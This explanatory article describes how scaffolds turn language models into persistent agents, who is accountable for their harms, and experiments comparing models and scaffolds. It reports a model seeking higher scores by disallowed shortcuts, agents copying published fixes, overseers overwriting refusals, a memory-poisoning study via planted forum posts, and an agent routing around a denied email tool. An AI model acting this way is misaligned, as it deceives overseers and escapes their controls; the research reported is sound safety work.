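# How Scaffolding Turns Language Models into Persistent Agents, and Who Is Accountable for Them

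## The model, the scaffold and the parties behind an agent

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that repeatedly calls the model, carries out the actions its output names, and feeds the results back in. Engineers call this software the scaffold, or harness. Agents write and repair programs, browse the web, manage calendars and answer mail, and in 2026 several companies began to offer versions that run around the clock. When an agent does harm, the cause may be the model, the scaffold, the permissions someone granted or the instruction someone typed. Each of these often comes from a different person or company.

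### What a language model does

A language model is a mathematical function. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and its output is a probability for every token that could come next:

p_θ(x_{n+1} | x_1, x_2, …, x_n)

Here x_1 to x_n are the tokens so far, and θ is the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training. The function yields one set of probabilities and stops. To produce a whole reply, ordinary software picks a token, appends it to the input and runs the function again, until it picks a token that marks the end of the text. People usually count this whole process as one call.

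A language model retains nothing from one call to the next, which is why ByteByteGo's *The Agent Loop*, an explainer for software engineers, describes the bare model as a stateless function. A chatbot seems to remember earlier messages because the application sends the entire conversation again with every new one. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, relied on this when testing agents built on GPT-4 and Claude. If a model refused a step, a human overseer replaced the refusal in the record with a line of agreement. The model usually carried on from the altered text, since it had no other record to compare it with. A model also does nothing between calls, when its weights are just files stored on a disk.

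The output of a call depends heavily on how the developer trained the model. A base model has learned only to continue text. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, because lists of questions are common in writing. An instruction-trained model is a base model trained further on example replies and on people's ratings of replies. It is still a function from text to probabilities, but its new weights make a helpful answer the likely continuation of a request, and a refusal the likely continuation of a request for help with fraud.

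An agent-trained model has also gone through reinforcement learning on tasks that take many steps. The training software places the model in a working environment, such as a web browser or a code repository with a terminal, and lets it act until the task ends. A program then scores the result, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make the choices in high-scoring runs more likely. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, lists planning, tool use, checking intermediate results and recovering from errors among the behaviours that developers now train into models this way. Developers previously had to supply these behaviours through prompts and scaffold code. If the score depends only on the outcome, training reinforces whatever led to a high-scoring outcome, which can include a shortcut nobody intended.

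Base, instruction-trained and agent-trained models are all passive in the sense that each runs only when called, returns text and stops. But "passive" is a poor description of what an agent-trained model has learned to do during a run. A chess engine also sits idle until someone sets up a position, and then it plays to win. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do unaided, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often pursued a higher score by means the task disallowed, and did so more often than any other public model METR had run in the same scaffold. METR also notes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of tasks can influence such rates. Knowing that a model "only responds to prompts" therefore tells us very little about where a particular behaviour came from.

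### What the scaffold adds

The scaffold is everything between that function and the world. In the agents that Kinniment and colleagues built, a program sent the model a goal and a list of possible actions, carried out the action named in the model's text, and added the result to the model's next input. Some scaffolds also have a timer that starts a run without a message from a person, and files that keep notes from one run for the next.

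Guo and colleagues describe an agent as a pair, ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model and H the harness, and divide the harness's work into six jobs. The harness turns screens, files and logs into text the model can use. It selects what goes into the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in per call. It runs the loop and stops it. It converts the model's tool calls, which are structured requests such as "send this email", into real actions. It stores plans, records and files. It also checks and restrains the run through tests, permission gates and spending limits. None of these jobs needs a language model, though some harnesses use one for parts of them.

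In what ByteByteGo calls a workflow, a program calls a model repeatedly, but the developer fixes the steps in advance, such as drafting an outline, expanding it and translating it. In an agent, the model's output determines the next step and normally ends the run too, with a limit on the number of turns as a safety net. In *RoboARCade* (2026), a benchmark for controlling robots, a run likewise ends when the agent declares the task done or exhausts its budget of steps or time. The benchmark tests each model together with a scaffold, running Claude models in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT models in OpenAI's Codex. Results from such a test describe a model in a particular scaffold, even if a headline mentions only "Claude" or "GPT".

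### From ReAct to the always-on assistant

Most agents still follow a pattern from *ReAct* (2022), by Yao, Zhao and colleagues at Princeton and Google. They put a few worked examples in the prompt of PaLM-540B, a Google base model, without changing its weights. The model then alternated written thoughts with actions, such as a Wikipedia search, and a program appended each result as an observation. In a text-based household game, with only one or two examples, it beat systems specially trained for the game by 34 percentage points. Hobbyists took up the idea in the spring of 2023. As Kahn (2023) reported in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, Toran Bruce Richards, a developer in Edinburgh, posted Auto-GPT on 30 March, and Yohei Nakajima, a venture investor in Seattle, wrote its simpler rival BabyAGI. The documentation of BabyAGI describes 140 lines of code around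 an "infinite loop" that takes the first task from a list, sends it to the model, stores the result, asks the model for new tasks and reorders the list. Nakajima's first version only wrote its answers down, but other developers soon made versions that acted on the internet.

Coding agents followed in 2024 and 2025. Programming suits the loop because a program's tests show at once whether a step worked. Guo and colleagues note that SWE-agent, an early research system, improved substantially when its commands and displays were redesigned, while the model stayed the same. Commercial products such as Devin, Claude Code and Codex came to work across whole repositories. In 2026 developers applied the same machinery to people's private affairs. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) covers a major update to OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. ClawBeat's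 *The tech battle to build your AI assistant* (2026), a digest of an Axios report, lists rival assistants from Meta, Apple, SpaceXAI and a newcomer called Instinct, and notes that OpenAI had hired OpenClaw's creator. ClawBeat's *The Battle to Be Your Personal AI Agent Is Here* (2026), published ten days later, covers OpenAI's always-on agents, named Dots.

The early systems were bad at getting unstuck. Yao and colleagues examined a sample of failed question-answering runs and attributed 47% of the failures to faulty reasoning, including cases where the model kept repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. A year later, Kinniment and colleagues tested four agents on twelve tasks, and the agents completed only the easiest. They wrote plausible plans and carried out many individual steps, but failed at the first real difficulty. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large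 Language Models* (2024) traces ReAct's gains to the close resemblance between the examples in the prompt and the task at hand, and finds that changes as slight as substituting synonyms could hurt performance. This is a serious objection to the idea that writing out thoughts had taught a model to plan, but it does not apply to the agent loop itself.

Long tasks are hard for an agent that can't recover from mistakes. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and any mistake makes the run fail, a run of twenty steps succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A 50% chance of completing a hundred steps would require about 99.3% reliability per step. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes can succeed more often than this, and newer models differ most from older ones in this ability. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) attributes the progress mainly to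 greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with improved reasoning and tool use.

METR measures agents by their 50% time horizon, which is the length of task they complete half the time. Task length is the time a skilled human needs. In revised estimates, METR (2026) put the GPT-4 of March 2023 at 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, at 320 minutes, with a margin of 170 to 729. In June 2026, it put GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11.3 hours if disallowed shortcuts count as failures and beyond 270 hours if they count as successes, but it considers neither number robust. On its page of running results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. It also explains that the horizon measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as running time. A model with a five-hour horizon may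 run for much less or much more than five hours. METR still uses a ReAct scaffold for some of these tests, so much of the gain probably comes from better models running in the same basic loop.

### The parties, by way of an email assistant

Suppose a furniture importer gives its purchasing staff a personal assistant agent with access to their mailboxes. The agent sorts incoming mail, drafts replies and sends routine ones by itself. Ines, a purchaser, tells it to keep the suppliers up to date on the June order. Overnight, the agent emails one supplier's confidential price list to a competitor with almost the same name.

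| Party | In the example | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The company that trained the model and supplies it over the internet | Training, built-in refusals, terms of use |
| Scaffold developer | The team that wrote the assistant software | Default settings, including what the agent may do without asking |
| Plugin author | An independent programmer whose add-on turns names into email addresses | How the add-on handles two matching names |
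| Deployer | The importer, which installed the assistant and connected the mailboxes | Accounts, permissions, standing goals |
| User | Ines | The request |
| Affected outsider | The supplier whose prices leaked | Nothing; it never chose to deal with an agent |

The add-on found two matches and returned the first without a warning, and the model's output used that address. The scaffold sent the message without confirmation, a default the importer had left in place. Each part worked more or less as designed. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses such cases, where components that pass review individually do harm in combination. It treats the people who write add-ons, which OpenClaw calls skills, as separate parties, and cites a finding that over 90% of the popular skills on the marketplace ClawHub fail a security review.

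The scaffold developer continues to shape the agent after the first release. OpenClaw's release notes *v2026.10.1* (2026) cover changes to automations and a new way of discovering installed skills. A deployer that installs such an update may get an agent that behaves differently from the one it approved.

These are roles, and one party can hold several. OpenAI trains models and also writes scaffolds. ClawBeat's *OpenAI is building AI agents for everything. Will everyone use them?* (2026) describes one of them, ChatGPT Work, a version of Codex adapted for office workers. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home on a private mailbox is both deployer and user, and becomes a scaffold developer too if they rewrite part of the code. Several parties can also share a role. Some scaffolds send planning to one model and checking to another, so a single agent may have two or three model providers. Statutes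 define some of these roles differently, but when investigating what happened, it is safer to ask who performed each role than to start from company names.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

Being responsible for the leaked price list can mean having caused the leak, deserving blame for it, owing the supplier compensation, or having to explain what happened and put it right, and a different party may be responsible in each sense.

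For causation, Hu and colleagues offer a definition. The causal contribution of a party p to a harm ω, in a run τ, is

κ(p, ω, τ) = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ₋ₚ]

where τ₋ₚ is the same run with p's relevant decisions removed or neutralised. They admit that nobody observes κ directly and that investigators must estimate it, for instance from records and replays. Some invented numbers show how it behaves. Say the leak occurs in 40% of replays of that night. With a default that asks before sending, it occurs in 2%, and with an add-on that warns of double matches, in 5%. The scaffold developer's contribution is then 0.38 and the plugin author's 0.35. Together they exceed the 0.40 there was to explain, because either change alone would have prevented most of the leaks. Causal contributions are therefore not slices of a cake. And without Ines's request there would have been no message at all, which gives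 her 0.40, the largest figure of the three.

Hardly anyone would blame Ines most. Blame depends on what a party could have foreseen, which Hu and colleagues judge objectively, by what a reasonably informed actor in that role should have anticipated. A party cannot use its own failure to test or keep records as an excuse. Ines had no reason to expect a mix-up of addresses, but a plugin author with three bug reports about double matches did. The importer might also have hesitated before allowing unattended sending from mailboxes full of confidential prices.

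A party can owe compensation without deserving blame. Under strict liability, it pays for harm whether or not it took reasonable care. A contract can have a similar effect. For example, if the importer had promised to keep the prices secret, it may owe the supplier money however careful it was. For harm that their formula cannot assign to individual parties, Hu and colleagues propose that the institutions that could have closed the gap should pay, through standards, monitoring or a compensation scheme. This proposal does not follow from their causal measure.

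The duty to explain and correct depends on who holds the records and who can change the system. If the scaffold kept a trace, the time-ordered record of the agent's inputs and actions, the importer can read it. The importer can also switch off unattended sending the same morning. Only the plugin author can repair the official add-on, and only the scaffold developer can change the default for every other customer. The provider of the model that wrote the email may know least about how the wrong address got there. The supplier will not learn of the leak unless one of these parties tells it.

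## Finding where an agent's initiative comes from

A language model runs only when called. Four parts turn it into an agent that keeps working: a loop, a trigger, memory, and tools with the credentials to use them. *OpenClaw and Ollama in Agentic AI* (Roumeliotis and Sapkota, 2026) makes a similar distinction between Ollama, a program that runs models on the user's own computer, and OpenClaw, which schedules work, keeps notes and acts.

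To find out which part of an agent causes a behaviour, an investigator can remove one part, leave the others unchanged, and see whether the behaviour stops. This removal test is safest on a copy of the agent whose mail tool records messages instead of sending them.

| Part | What it does | Who sets it | What stops without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | Calls the model again after each action | The scaffold developer; the deployer may add limits | Work that takes more than one step |
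| Trigger | Starts a run when no person has written | The scaffold developer's defaults, the deployer, the user, sometimes the agent | Unprompted runs; the agent still answers messages |
| Memory | Carries text from one run into later ones | The scaffold developer designs it; users and the agent fill it | Plans and preferences from earlier runs |
| Tools and credentials | Turn the model's text into actions | Scaffold developers and plugin authors write the tools; the deployer grants the accounts | Every effect outside the conversation |

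### The loop

The agent loop fits in ten lines of code. In this sketch, `context` is the text the model receives, `tools` is the list of actions it can request, and `allowed` is the scaffold's permission check.

```
context = instructions + memory + message
for turn in range(max_turns):
    reply = model(context, tools)
    context = context + reply
    if reply.tool_calls is empty:
        return reply.text
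    for call in reply.tool_calls:
        result = run(call) if allowed(call) else "denied"
        context = context + result
return "turn limit reached"
```

Suppose Ines, the purchaser at the furniture importer, asks her email assistant to keep the suppliers up to date on the June order. On the first turn, the model outputs a request to search her mailbox for "June order". The scaffold runs the search and appends the result, an email in which a maker of table legs asks whether delivery on 12 June still stands. On the second turn, the model outputs a request to send that supplier a confirmation. The importer allows unattended sending, so the scaffold sends the email and appends "sent". On the third turn, the model outputs a sentence telling Ines that the supplier has the date. This output contains no tool call, so the condition on the fifth line holds and the run ends.

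The run ended when the model replied without a tool call, but only because the scaffold developer had chosen to treat such a reply as the end. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers who build on the loop inside Claude Code, gives the same rule. The run was "finished" only in the sense that the model had stopped making tool calls. Nobody checked whether a second supplier was also waiting for an answer.

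A scaffold can also call the model again after the model has stopped. If a scheduled job in OpenClaw returns only an interim message such as "on it", the scaffold prompts the model once more for the actual result. Some replies from OpenAI models include a signal that they are not final, and OpenClaw's *Agent loop* describes how the scaffold then makes another call even if the reply is plain text. Code like this may be part of the reason an agent seems unwilling to give up on a task.

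Default limits on the loop are looser than many deployers would guess. Anthropic sets no default maximum for turns or spending, though it recommends a budget for agents in production. OpenClaw gives each attempt by a model 48 hours by default. If that attempt fails and the scaffold switches to a fallback model, the 48 hours start again.

Without the loop, the model could request an action but would never receive the result. Investigators usually learn more by lowering the cap on turns than by removing the loop completely. In Anthropic's worked example, an agent repairs failing software tests in three turns of tool calls, followed by a closing message. A cap of two stops the agent after it has run the tests and read the files, before it changes anything. If a harmful act disappears under such a cap, investigators can infer that it needed several steps, but not where the goal came from.

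### The trigger

Ines's request is open-ended, but the run that answered it ended in seconds. Something has to start another run for the agent to keep anyone up to date.

An OpenClaw agent's initiative usually comes from the heartbeat. The Gateway, the OpenClaw program that runs in the background, sends the model a fixed prompt in the user's main conversation every 30 minutes by default. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the default is an hour if the agent connects to Anthropic with a login token. Many deployers will not have chosen the interval themselves. OpenClaw calls each wake-up a turn, but it is a full run of the loop and can include many model calls and actions.

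The model receives the heartbeat prompt as a user message, just as it would something Ines typed, so an investigator should not assume that a person wrote every "user" entry in a trace. An investigator can start with the markers in OpenClaw's transcripts, which distinguish heartbeat prompts from timed jobs and from notices that a background command has finished.

A checklist largely determines what the agent does when it wakes. In earlier versions, this was a file called HEARTBEAT.md, and the default prompt contained an instruction to read it and follow it strictly. The sample in OpenClaw's earlier documentation has three entries: look for anything urgent in the inboxes, check in lightly during the day if nothing else is pending, and write down what is missing when a task is blocked. Current versions keep the checklist in the Gateway's database under the name "monitor scratch". The user can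 replace it by running a command, and the agent can replace it during a heartbeat. Because the agent can write the instructions for its own next wake-up, it is useful to check who last changed them.

OpenClaw still runs the heartbeat if the checklist has been deleted, and then, in OpenClaw's words, "the model decides what to do". It skips the run to save money when the checklist exists but is effectively blank.

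The user sees very little of this. If nothing needs attention, the model is instructed to reply with a fixed code, formerly HEARTBEAT_OK and now NO_REPLY, and the scaffold discards the reply. The chat window also hides the heartbeat prompts, though the transcript may keep them. Alerts now go to the owner's direct messages by default, but previously the default was to run the heartbeat without delivering its reply externally. The agent can run 48 times in a day without the user seeing a message. A run can still have effects when its reply is discarded, since the model can send an email through a tool and then end with NO_REPLY.

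Timed jobs, which OpenClaw calls automations, are more specific. According to OpenClaw's *How automations work*, they run "inside the Gateway process, not inside the model". The Gateway stores them in a database, so they survive a restart. A user can create one directly. OpenClaw's prompt also tells the agent to offer a schedule if a user asks for much the same thing several times, restate it in plain words and create the job once the user agrees. The agent then runs the job immediately as a test. The confirmation step is guidance to the model, whereas permission rules in the scaffold actually restrict the tool that creates jobs.

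Outside events can start a run as well. OpenClaw's *Automation* lists incoming web requests from other services and new email from approved senders. The end of a long background command can also wake the agent. Standing orders give the agent lasting authority over some area of work, but they are only text that the scaffold loads into every conversation, so a trigger or a message still has to start the run.

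Until version 2026.8.1, OpenClaw also had an experimental feature that extracted possible follow-ups from conversations and raised them at a later heartbeat. A user who mentioned a dentist's appointment might have got a question about it days later. The question depended on this scaffold code, though to the user it would have looked like the model's own idea.

Other agent software uses similar designs. Hermes, an agent documented in Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, also receives heartbeats as ordinary user messages in the current conversation, while each scheduled job runs in a new conversation.

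Removing every trigger should end the unprompted runs. Setting OpenClaw's heartbeat interval to zero stops only the regular wake-ups, and a finished background command can still start a run. That run can last up to the usual 48 hours, while an ordinary heartbeat is limited to ten minutes by default.

Timed jobs need separate attention because deleting a conversation leaves its automations in place, according to OpenClaw's *Manage automations*. A user can therefore delete the chat in which a job began and still receive its messages. Archiving the conversation does disable its automations. Job lists show only enabled jobs unless the user asks for all of them.

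### Memory

A trigger explains why the agent started running at three in the morning, but not why it then wrote to the maker of table legs. The reason is often a note saved in its memory. OpenClaw keeps its memory mainly in plain text files, and its *Memory overview* says there is "no hidden state", meaning the model remembers only what someone or something has saved to disk. The most important files are listed below.

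| File | What it holds | When the model receives it |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Standing instructions from people | At the start of every session |
| USER.md | The user's preferences, written as directives | At the start of a session |
| MEMORY.md | Curated facts and decisions | At the start of a session |
| Dated daily notes | Observations and running context | When a search finds them; the last two days' notes also load after a reset |
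| DREAMS.md | Summaries of changes to memory | Never automatically; it is for people to read |

The agent writes daily notes as it works and can later search them by keyword or meaning, so a search for "delivery dates" may find a note about "shipping in June". Entries in MEMORY.md and USER.md can also carry trigger phrases. According to OpenClaw's *Memory architecture*, when an incoming message closely matches a trigger phrase, the scaffold adds that entry to the model's input without the agent searching for it, up to three entries per turn.

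Long conversations also prompt an agent to save notes. When the context window is nearly full, the scaffold performs compaction, replacing older text with a shorter summary. Anything the summary omits disappears from the model's input, so before compacting, OpenClaw runs a silent turn that reminds the agent to save important details to the day's note. A scheduled process called dreaming then sorts through the accumulated notes and copies some into MEMORY.md, favouring those that have repeatedly proved useful. The silent turn and dreaming are both on by default, so an agent's long-term memory can change overnight without a request from anyone.

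Suppose Ines writes on Monday, "This week, send the leg maker our stock figures every morning." The agent saves "Send the leg maker stock figures every morning," omitting the words that limited the request to a week. The following Monday, a heartbeat run searches the notes and finds this sentence. The model receives everything as text in one input, so nothing forces it to treat the note as a record of an old request rather than a current one. The agent sends the figures, which Ines had requested only for the previous week.

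OpenClaw recommends that such notes include who gave the instruction, when it applies and when it expires. It also warns that memory "does not enforce policy", so a note reading "ask Ines before sending" is only a request to the model and doesn't prevent it from sending. OpenClaw deliberately has USER.md entries written as instructions, beginning with words like "Always" or "Never", because models tend to stop applying a preference that only appears somewhere in a long context.

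Removing memory means starting a fresh conversation with all these stores out of reach. If the agent still writes to the leg maker, the idea must come from its standing instructions, its checklist, a timed job or something in the mailbox. Deleting MEMORY.md alone is a poor test, since the same sentence may survive in a daily note or an old transcript. OpenClaw has a command for forgetting chosen sessions, but its *Memory provenance and deletion* cautions that the command does not erase everything the agent has seen or written.

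### Outside content in the background

Together, the heartbeat and memory create a risk that neither creates alone. A heartbeat run may read email, news or web forums, and by default it does so in the same conversation the user will return to. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether false information could pass this way from a page the user never saw into advice the agent later gave them.

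The researchers built a private copy of Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, and let five OpenClaw agents browse it during heartbeats. All five used Claude Haiku 4.5 but had different personalities, which OpenClaw stores in a file called SOUL.md. The researchers wrote nine false or misleading posts. Three recommended software versions with known security flaws, three promoted risky financial products, and three cited academic papers that do not exist. The posts contained no hidden commands. After the heartbeat, each agent received an ordinary question on the same subject as the post. The researchers also used Claude Haiku 4.5 to classify whether the answer had followed the post.

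When the question came in the same conversation and the false post was presented most persuasively, the agent configured as bold followed the post in 61% of cases and the sceptical agent in 17%. Both used the same model, so the difference came from the text describing their personalities, which a deployer or user can edit. Agreement among the commenters influenced the agents more than the post author's standing did. Giving the agents a web search tool did not reliably help, partly because they did not always use it.

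Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the false information would last. After the heartbeat and some unrelated tasks, the user asked the agent, with varying forcefulness, to save what it had learned. The researchers then asked the question in a new conversation. The agent had read either the false post alone or twenty posts that included it. The figures are percentages of runs without web search.

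| The user's request to save | Saved, post read alone | Followed later, post read alone | Saved, one post in twenty | Followed later, one post in twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Casual hint | 26.7 | 17.8 | 8.9 | 4.4 |
| Polite request | 40.0 | 24.4 | 17.8 | 11.1 |
| Direct instruction | 64.4 | 42.2 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| Request to review the session and update MEMORY.md | 91.1 | 75.6 | 28.9 | 17.8 |

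The high figures in the bottom row come from runs in which an agent read one planted post and was then explicitly asked to save its findings. In the more realistic feed, the false claim changed a later answer in at most 17.8% of runs, or 11.1% when the agent could search the web. Five agents and nine posts make 45 combinations, and every percentage in the table is a multiple of 1/45. The 17.8% is therefore probably eight runs, and the dip after a direct instruction in the last two columns may well be chance. Still, those eight runs are enough to show that a false claim in a feed can change an agent's later answers, and it is normal for a user to ask an agent to save the day's lessons.

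The experiments used one small model and the OpenClaw version of 24 January 2026. Zhang and colleagues suggested recording the source of each memory and running heartbeats in a separate conversation, but they did not test any remedies.

OpenClaw now labels each indexed memory by origin, in database fields that the model cannot alter by writing text. Heartbeat sessions and scheduled jobs no longer supply candidates for long-term memory, and dreaming excludes content from untrusted sources. Once a tool returns something from the web, everything the model writes for the rest of that turn also counts as untrusted. This rule doesn't take effect if the tool fails to declare that its results come from the network.

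Heartbeats can run in a separate conversation, but this option is off by default, so the new labels protect long-term memory better than they protect the conversation the user comes back to. OpenClaw estimates that using a separate conversation reduces a heartbeat's input from about 100,000 tokens to between 2,000 and 5,000. However, the agent then no longer knows what the user was just discussing.

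### Tools and credentials

None of this reaches a supplier until the scaffold carries out a tool call. The call consists of a tool's name, such as "send email", and its arguments, such as the recipient and the message. The scaffold checks that the arguments have the right form and that its rules allow the call. Ordinary program code then connects to the mail service, using a password or access token that the deployer supplied, and sends the message. The model doesn't need to receive the password or token. The mail service treats the email as coming from the importer.

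An approval step can come between the model's request and this code. In Anthropic's scaffold, the developer can approve some tools in advance, block others, and route calls to the rest to a function that may ask a person. If no such function exists, the scaffold refuses those calls in its default mode. OpenClaw lets a plugin inspect each call and block it, and no later plugin can reverse the block. Another check can cancel a message just before OpenClaw sends it. OpenClaw also pauses the agent's time limit while the agent waits for approval.

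People can also approve an action earlier, for example when they agree to a timed job, which is convenient but means they are approving a plan. On the night the agent leaked the price list, an approval request at the moment of sending could have shown Ines the competitor's address next to the attachment. If she had instead approved a weekly job to "update the suppliers", she would have had no address to check, and her one approval would have covered every later run.

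When a tool call is refused, the scaffold returns the refusal to the model as the result of the call, and the run continues. Anthropic notes that the model then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. This is often what the deployer wants, but an agent that cannot use the email tool may still be able to send email from a command line.

Removing a tool tests only one of the routes an agent might use to send email. Revoking the access token at the mail service closes every route that depends on that token, whatever the model writes. If messages continue to go out, the agent has another credential, and finding it is urgent. A model with no tools can still write "I have emailed the supplier", but the sentence will be false.

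### Running the test on the email assistant

Suppose the importer's agent has written to the leg maker at about three o'clock on several nights, and nobody knows why. The transcript shows that a heartbeat started each run. The importer makes a copy of the agent with a mail tool that records messages. The messages stop when the importer switches off the copy's heartbeat, and they also stop when the importer switches the heartbeat back on but hides the notes.

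The heartbeat triggered the agent and the notes gave it the task. Both were necessary, so neither should be named as the only source. Investigators could also wrongly rule out a cause. If the messages had continued without the heartbeat, it might still have caused the earlier ones, with a timed job now triggering the agent instead. Investigators need to list all the triggers before they rely on the result of removing one.

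They also need enough repetitions, because a model's output varies from run to run. If the agent wrote to the leg maker on one night in five, a single night without a message after a change would be little evidence that the change had an effect, because there was an 80% chance of such a night anyway. The probability of getting only such nights by chance would not fall below 5% until there had been 14 in a row.

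### Thirty days of heartbeats

A small risk in each run adds up, because a heartbeat produces so many runs. If every run has the same probability p of a harmful act, independently of the others, the probability of at least one in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A 30-minute heartbeat produces 1,440 runs in 30 days. If each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a harmful act, a number chosen only for illustration, the probability of at least one harmful act is 1 − 0.999¹⁴⁴⁰, or about 76%. An hourly heartbeat produces 720 runs and a probability of about 51%. Halving the number of runs therefore halves the expected number of harmful acts, from 1.44 to 0.72, but reduces the probability of at least one by only a third. If the deployer keeps the 30-minute interval but restricts runs to between 9 a.m. and 10 p.m., 780 runs remain and the probability is about 54%.

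With memory, the runs are no longer independent, because a false note from run 200 can be in the model's input for run 201 and every run after it. Suppose no run is harmful at first, but each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving a false note, and every run after that has a 1 in 10 chance of acting on it harmfully. The probability of at least one harmful act in 30 days is still about 76%, but the expected number rises from 1.44 to about 68, because a false note keeps causing harm until someone finds it.

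Notes can also lower the risk, for instance when Ines corrects a mistake and the agent saves the correction. Either way, a quiet first fortnight is weaker evidence about the second than the formula implies, because the agent has different notes on day 15 than it had on day 1.

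## Testing whether a behaviour comes from the model or the scaffold

An investigator can switch off an agent's heartbeat or hide its notes and see which behaviours stop. To learn what the model contributes, the investigator has to replace it with another model and compare the agent's behaviour, because removing the model would stop the agent entirely.

Suppose the furniture importer writes 200 test requests for its email assistant, many of which give the assistant a chance to break a rule. The importer runs them on a copy of the assistant and counts the violations. It then repeats the test with the same model in a different scaffold, and again with a different model in the original scaffold. It also reruns the test on the original pairing. Two runs of an identical assistant will produce different results on some requests, so a swap has a detectable effect only if it changes more results than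 a rerun does.

Testing one model in several scaffolds shows only how that model reacts to a change of scaffold, and another model might react differently. A crossed design, which tests every model in every scaffold, shows whether the models' reactions differ.

Tasks, permissions and network access have to stay the same when the model or scaffold is swapped, because they can also affect behaviour. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) gave coding agents real software faults to repair. The agents had web access in early runs, and in 71% of the runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models they downloaded the published fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network. They also cite a benchmark on which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test software and 73.4% with a full one, so a scaffold may score badly only because it was poorly connected.

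### What a rerun changes by itself

Liu and Han ran seven models in three scaffolds: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every step, while mini-SWE-agent sends about 800, gives the model a single command-line tool and never shortens the history. On the 45 hardest tasks, Liu and Han counted how many outcomes flipped between pass and fail from one run to another. For five of the models, they also scored how similar the sets of edited files were, with 1 meaning identical.

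| What changed between two runs | Tasks that flipped (median) | Overlap of edited files |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% | 0.80 |
| The scaffold | 13% | 0.79 |
| The model | 26% | 0.74 |

Changing the scaffold altered about as many outcomes as rerunning the tests unchanged. Changes from pass to fail mostly offset changes from fail to pass, so the overall pass rates changed less than the individual outcomes did.

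A single run can mislead even on a large set of tasks. Liu and Han tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash twice on 445 further tasks. The first time, no two scaffolds differed by more than 0.2 percentage points. The second time, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, a statistically significant gap that would have looked like a scaffold effect if this had been the only run. Over both runs together, no difference was significant.

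Some scaffold effects were larger than this noise. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode's pass rate was 8 to 9 points lower than those of the other two scaffolds, probably because of how it handled long responses. Scaffolds cap the length of a single model response, and when a response hit the cap, Claude Code prompted the model to continue but OpenCode did not. Of the 34 OpenCode runs that ended this way, 33 failed. When Liu and Han raised the cap on the affected tasks, passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, which is suggestive but not statistically significant. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, OpenCode's pass rate was 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent's.

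### Scaffolds that suit one model and not another

Other crossed experiments also found effects that depend on the pairing of model and scaffold. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined four scaffolds with four models on up to six benchmarks and ran every task four times. On a set of 45 software repairs, which of two models scored higher depended on the scaffold. The figures are average percentages of tasks solved.

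| Model | In Codex CLI | In OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 36.1 | 32.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 30.6 | 62.8 |

Moving from Codex CLI to OpenCode lowered the DeepSeek model's score by about 4 points and raised the MiniMax model's by 32. Someone who tested both models only in Codex CLI would have concluded that DeepSeek's was better.

To measure how well a particular model and scaffold suit each other, *When Agents Fail* uses an interaction residual:

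Δ_{m,h} = v_{m,h} − v_{m,·} − v_{·,h} + v_{·,·}

Here v_{m,h} is the result for model m in scaffold h, v_{m,·} is the model's average over all scaffolds, v_{·,h} is the scaffold's average over all models, and v_{·,·} is the average over all pairings. A residual of zero means that the pairing did as well as the averages predict. The researchers applied the formula to the share of runs that ended normally and left something to score, right or wrong. Kimi K2.7 in Codex CLI was 17.6 points below the prediction on the software repairs and 14.4 points above it on a test of long-context planning. Over six benchmarks its residual was 0.1.

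Scaffold effects can also cancel out across models. In *SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), four models attempted 98 scientific tasks in both Claude Code and Codex. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 14.12 points higher in Claude Code than in Codex, and Kimi K3 scored 6.60 higher, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 15.47 lower and Seed2.1 Pro 5.59 lower. Averaged over the four models, the difference between the scaffolds is less than a tenth of a point, which would mislead anyone choosing a scaffold for Gemini.

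*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) makes the widest comparison, testing ten models in seven scaffolds, including OpenClaw, on 274 general office and software tasks. The gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine models and 39.2 points for Qwen3.8-27B. But each combination ran only once, so chance would produce a gap between the best and worst of seven results even if the scaffolds were equally good. The smaller gaps are therefore probably overstated, though the 39.2-point gap is far too large to dismiss in this way.

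### Rule-breaking in a simulated bank

All of these experiments measured how much work an agent completed. They provide little direct evidence about conduct, because a capable agent can still break rules. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested conduct in a simulated retail bank whose manual paraphrases EU rules on credit, payments, investments, data protection and money laundering, and sometimes makes them stricter. The simulation did not block forbidden actions, so any that the agent attempted succeeded.

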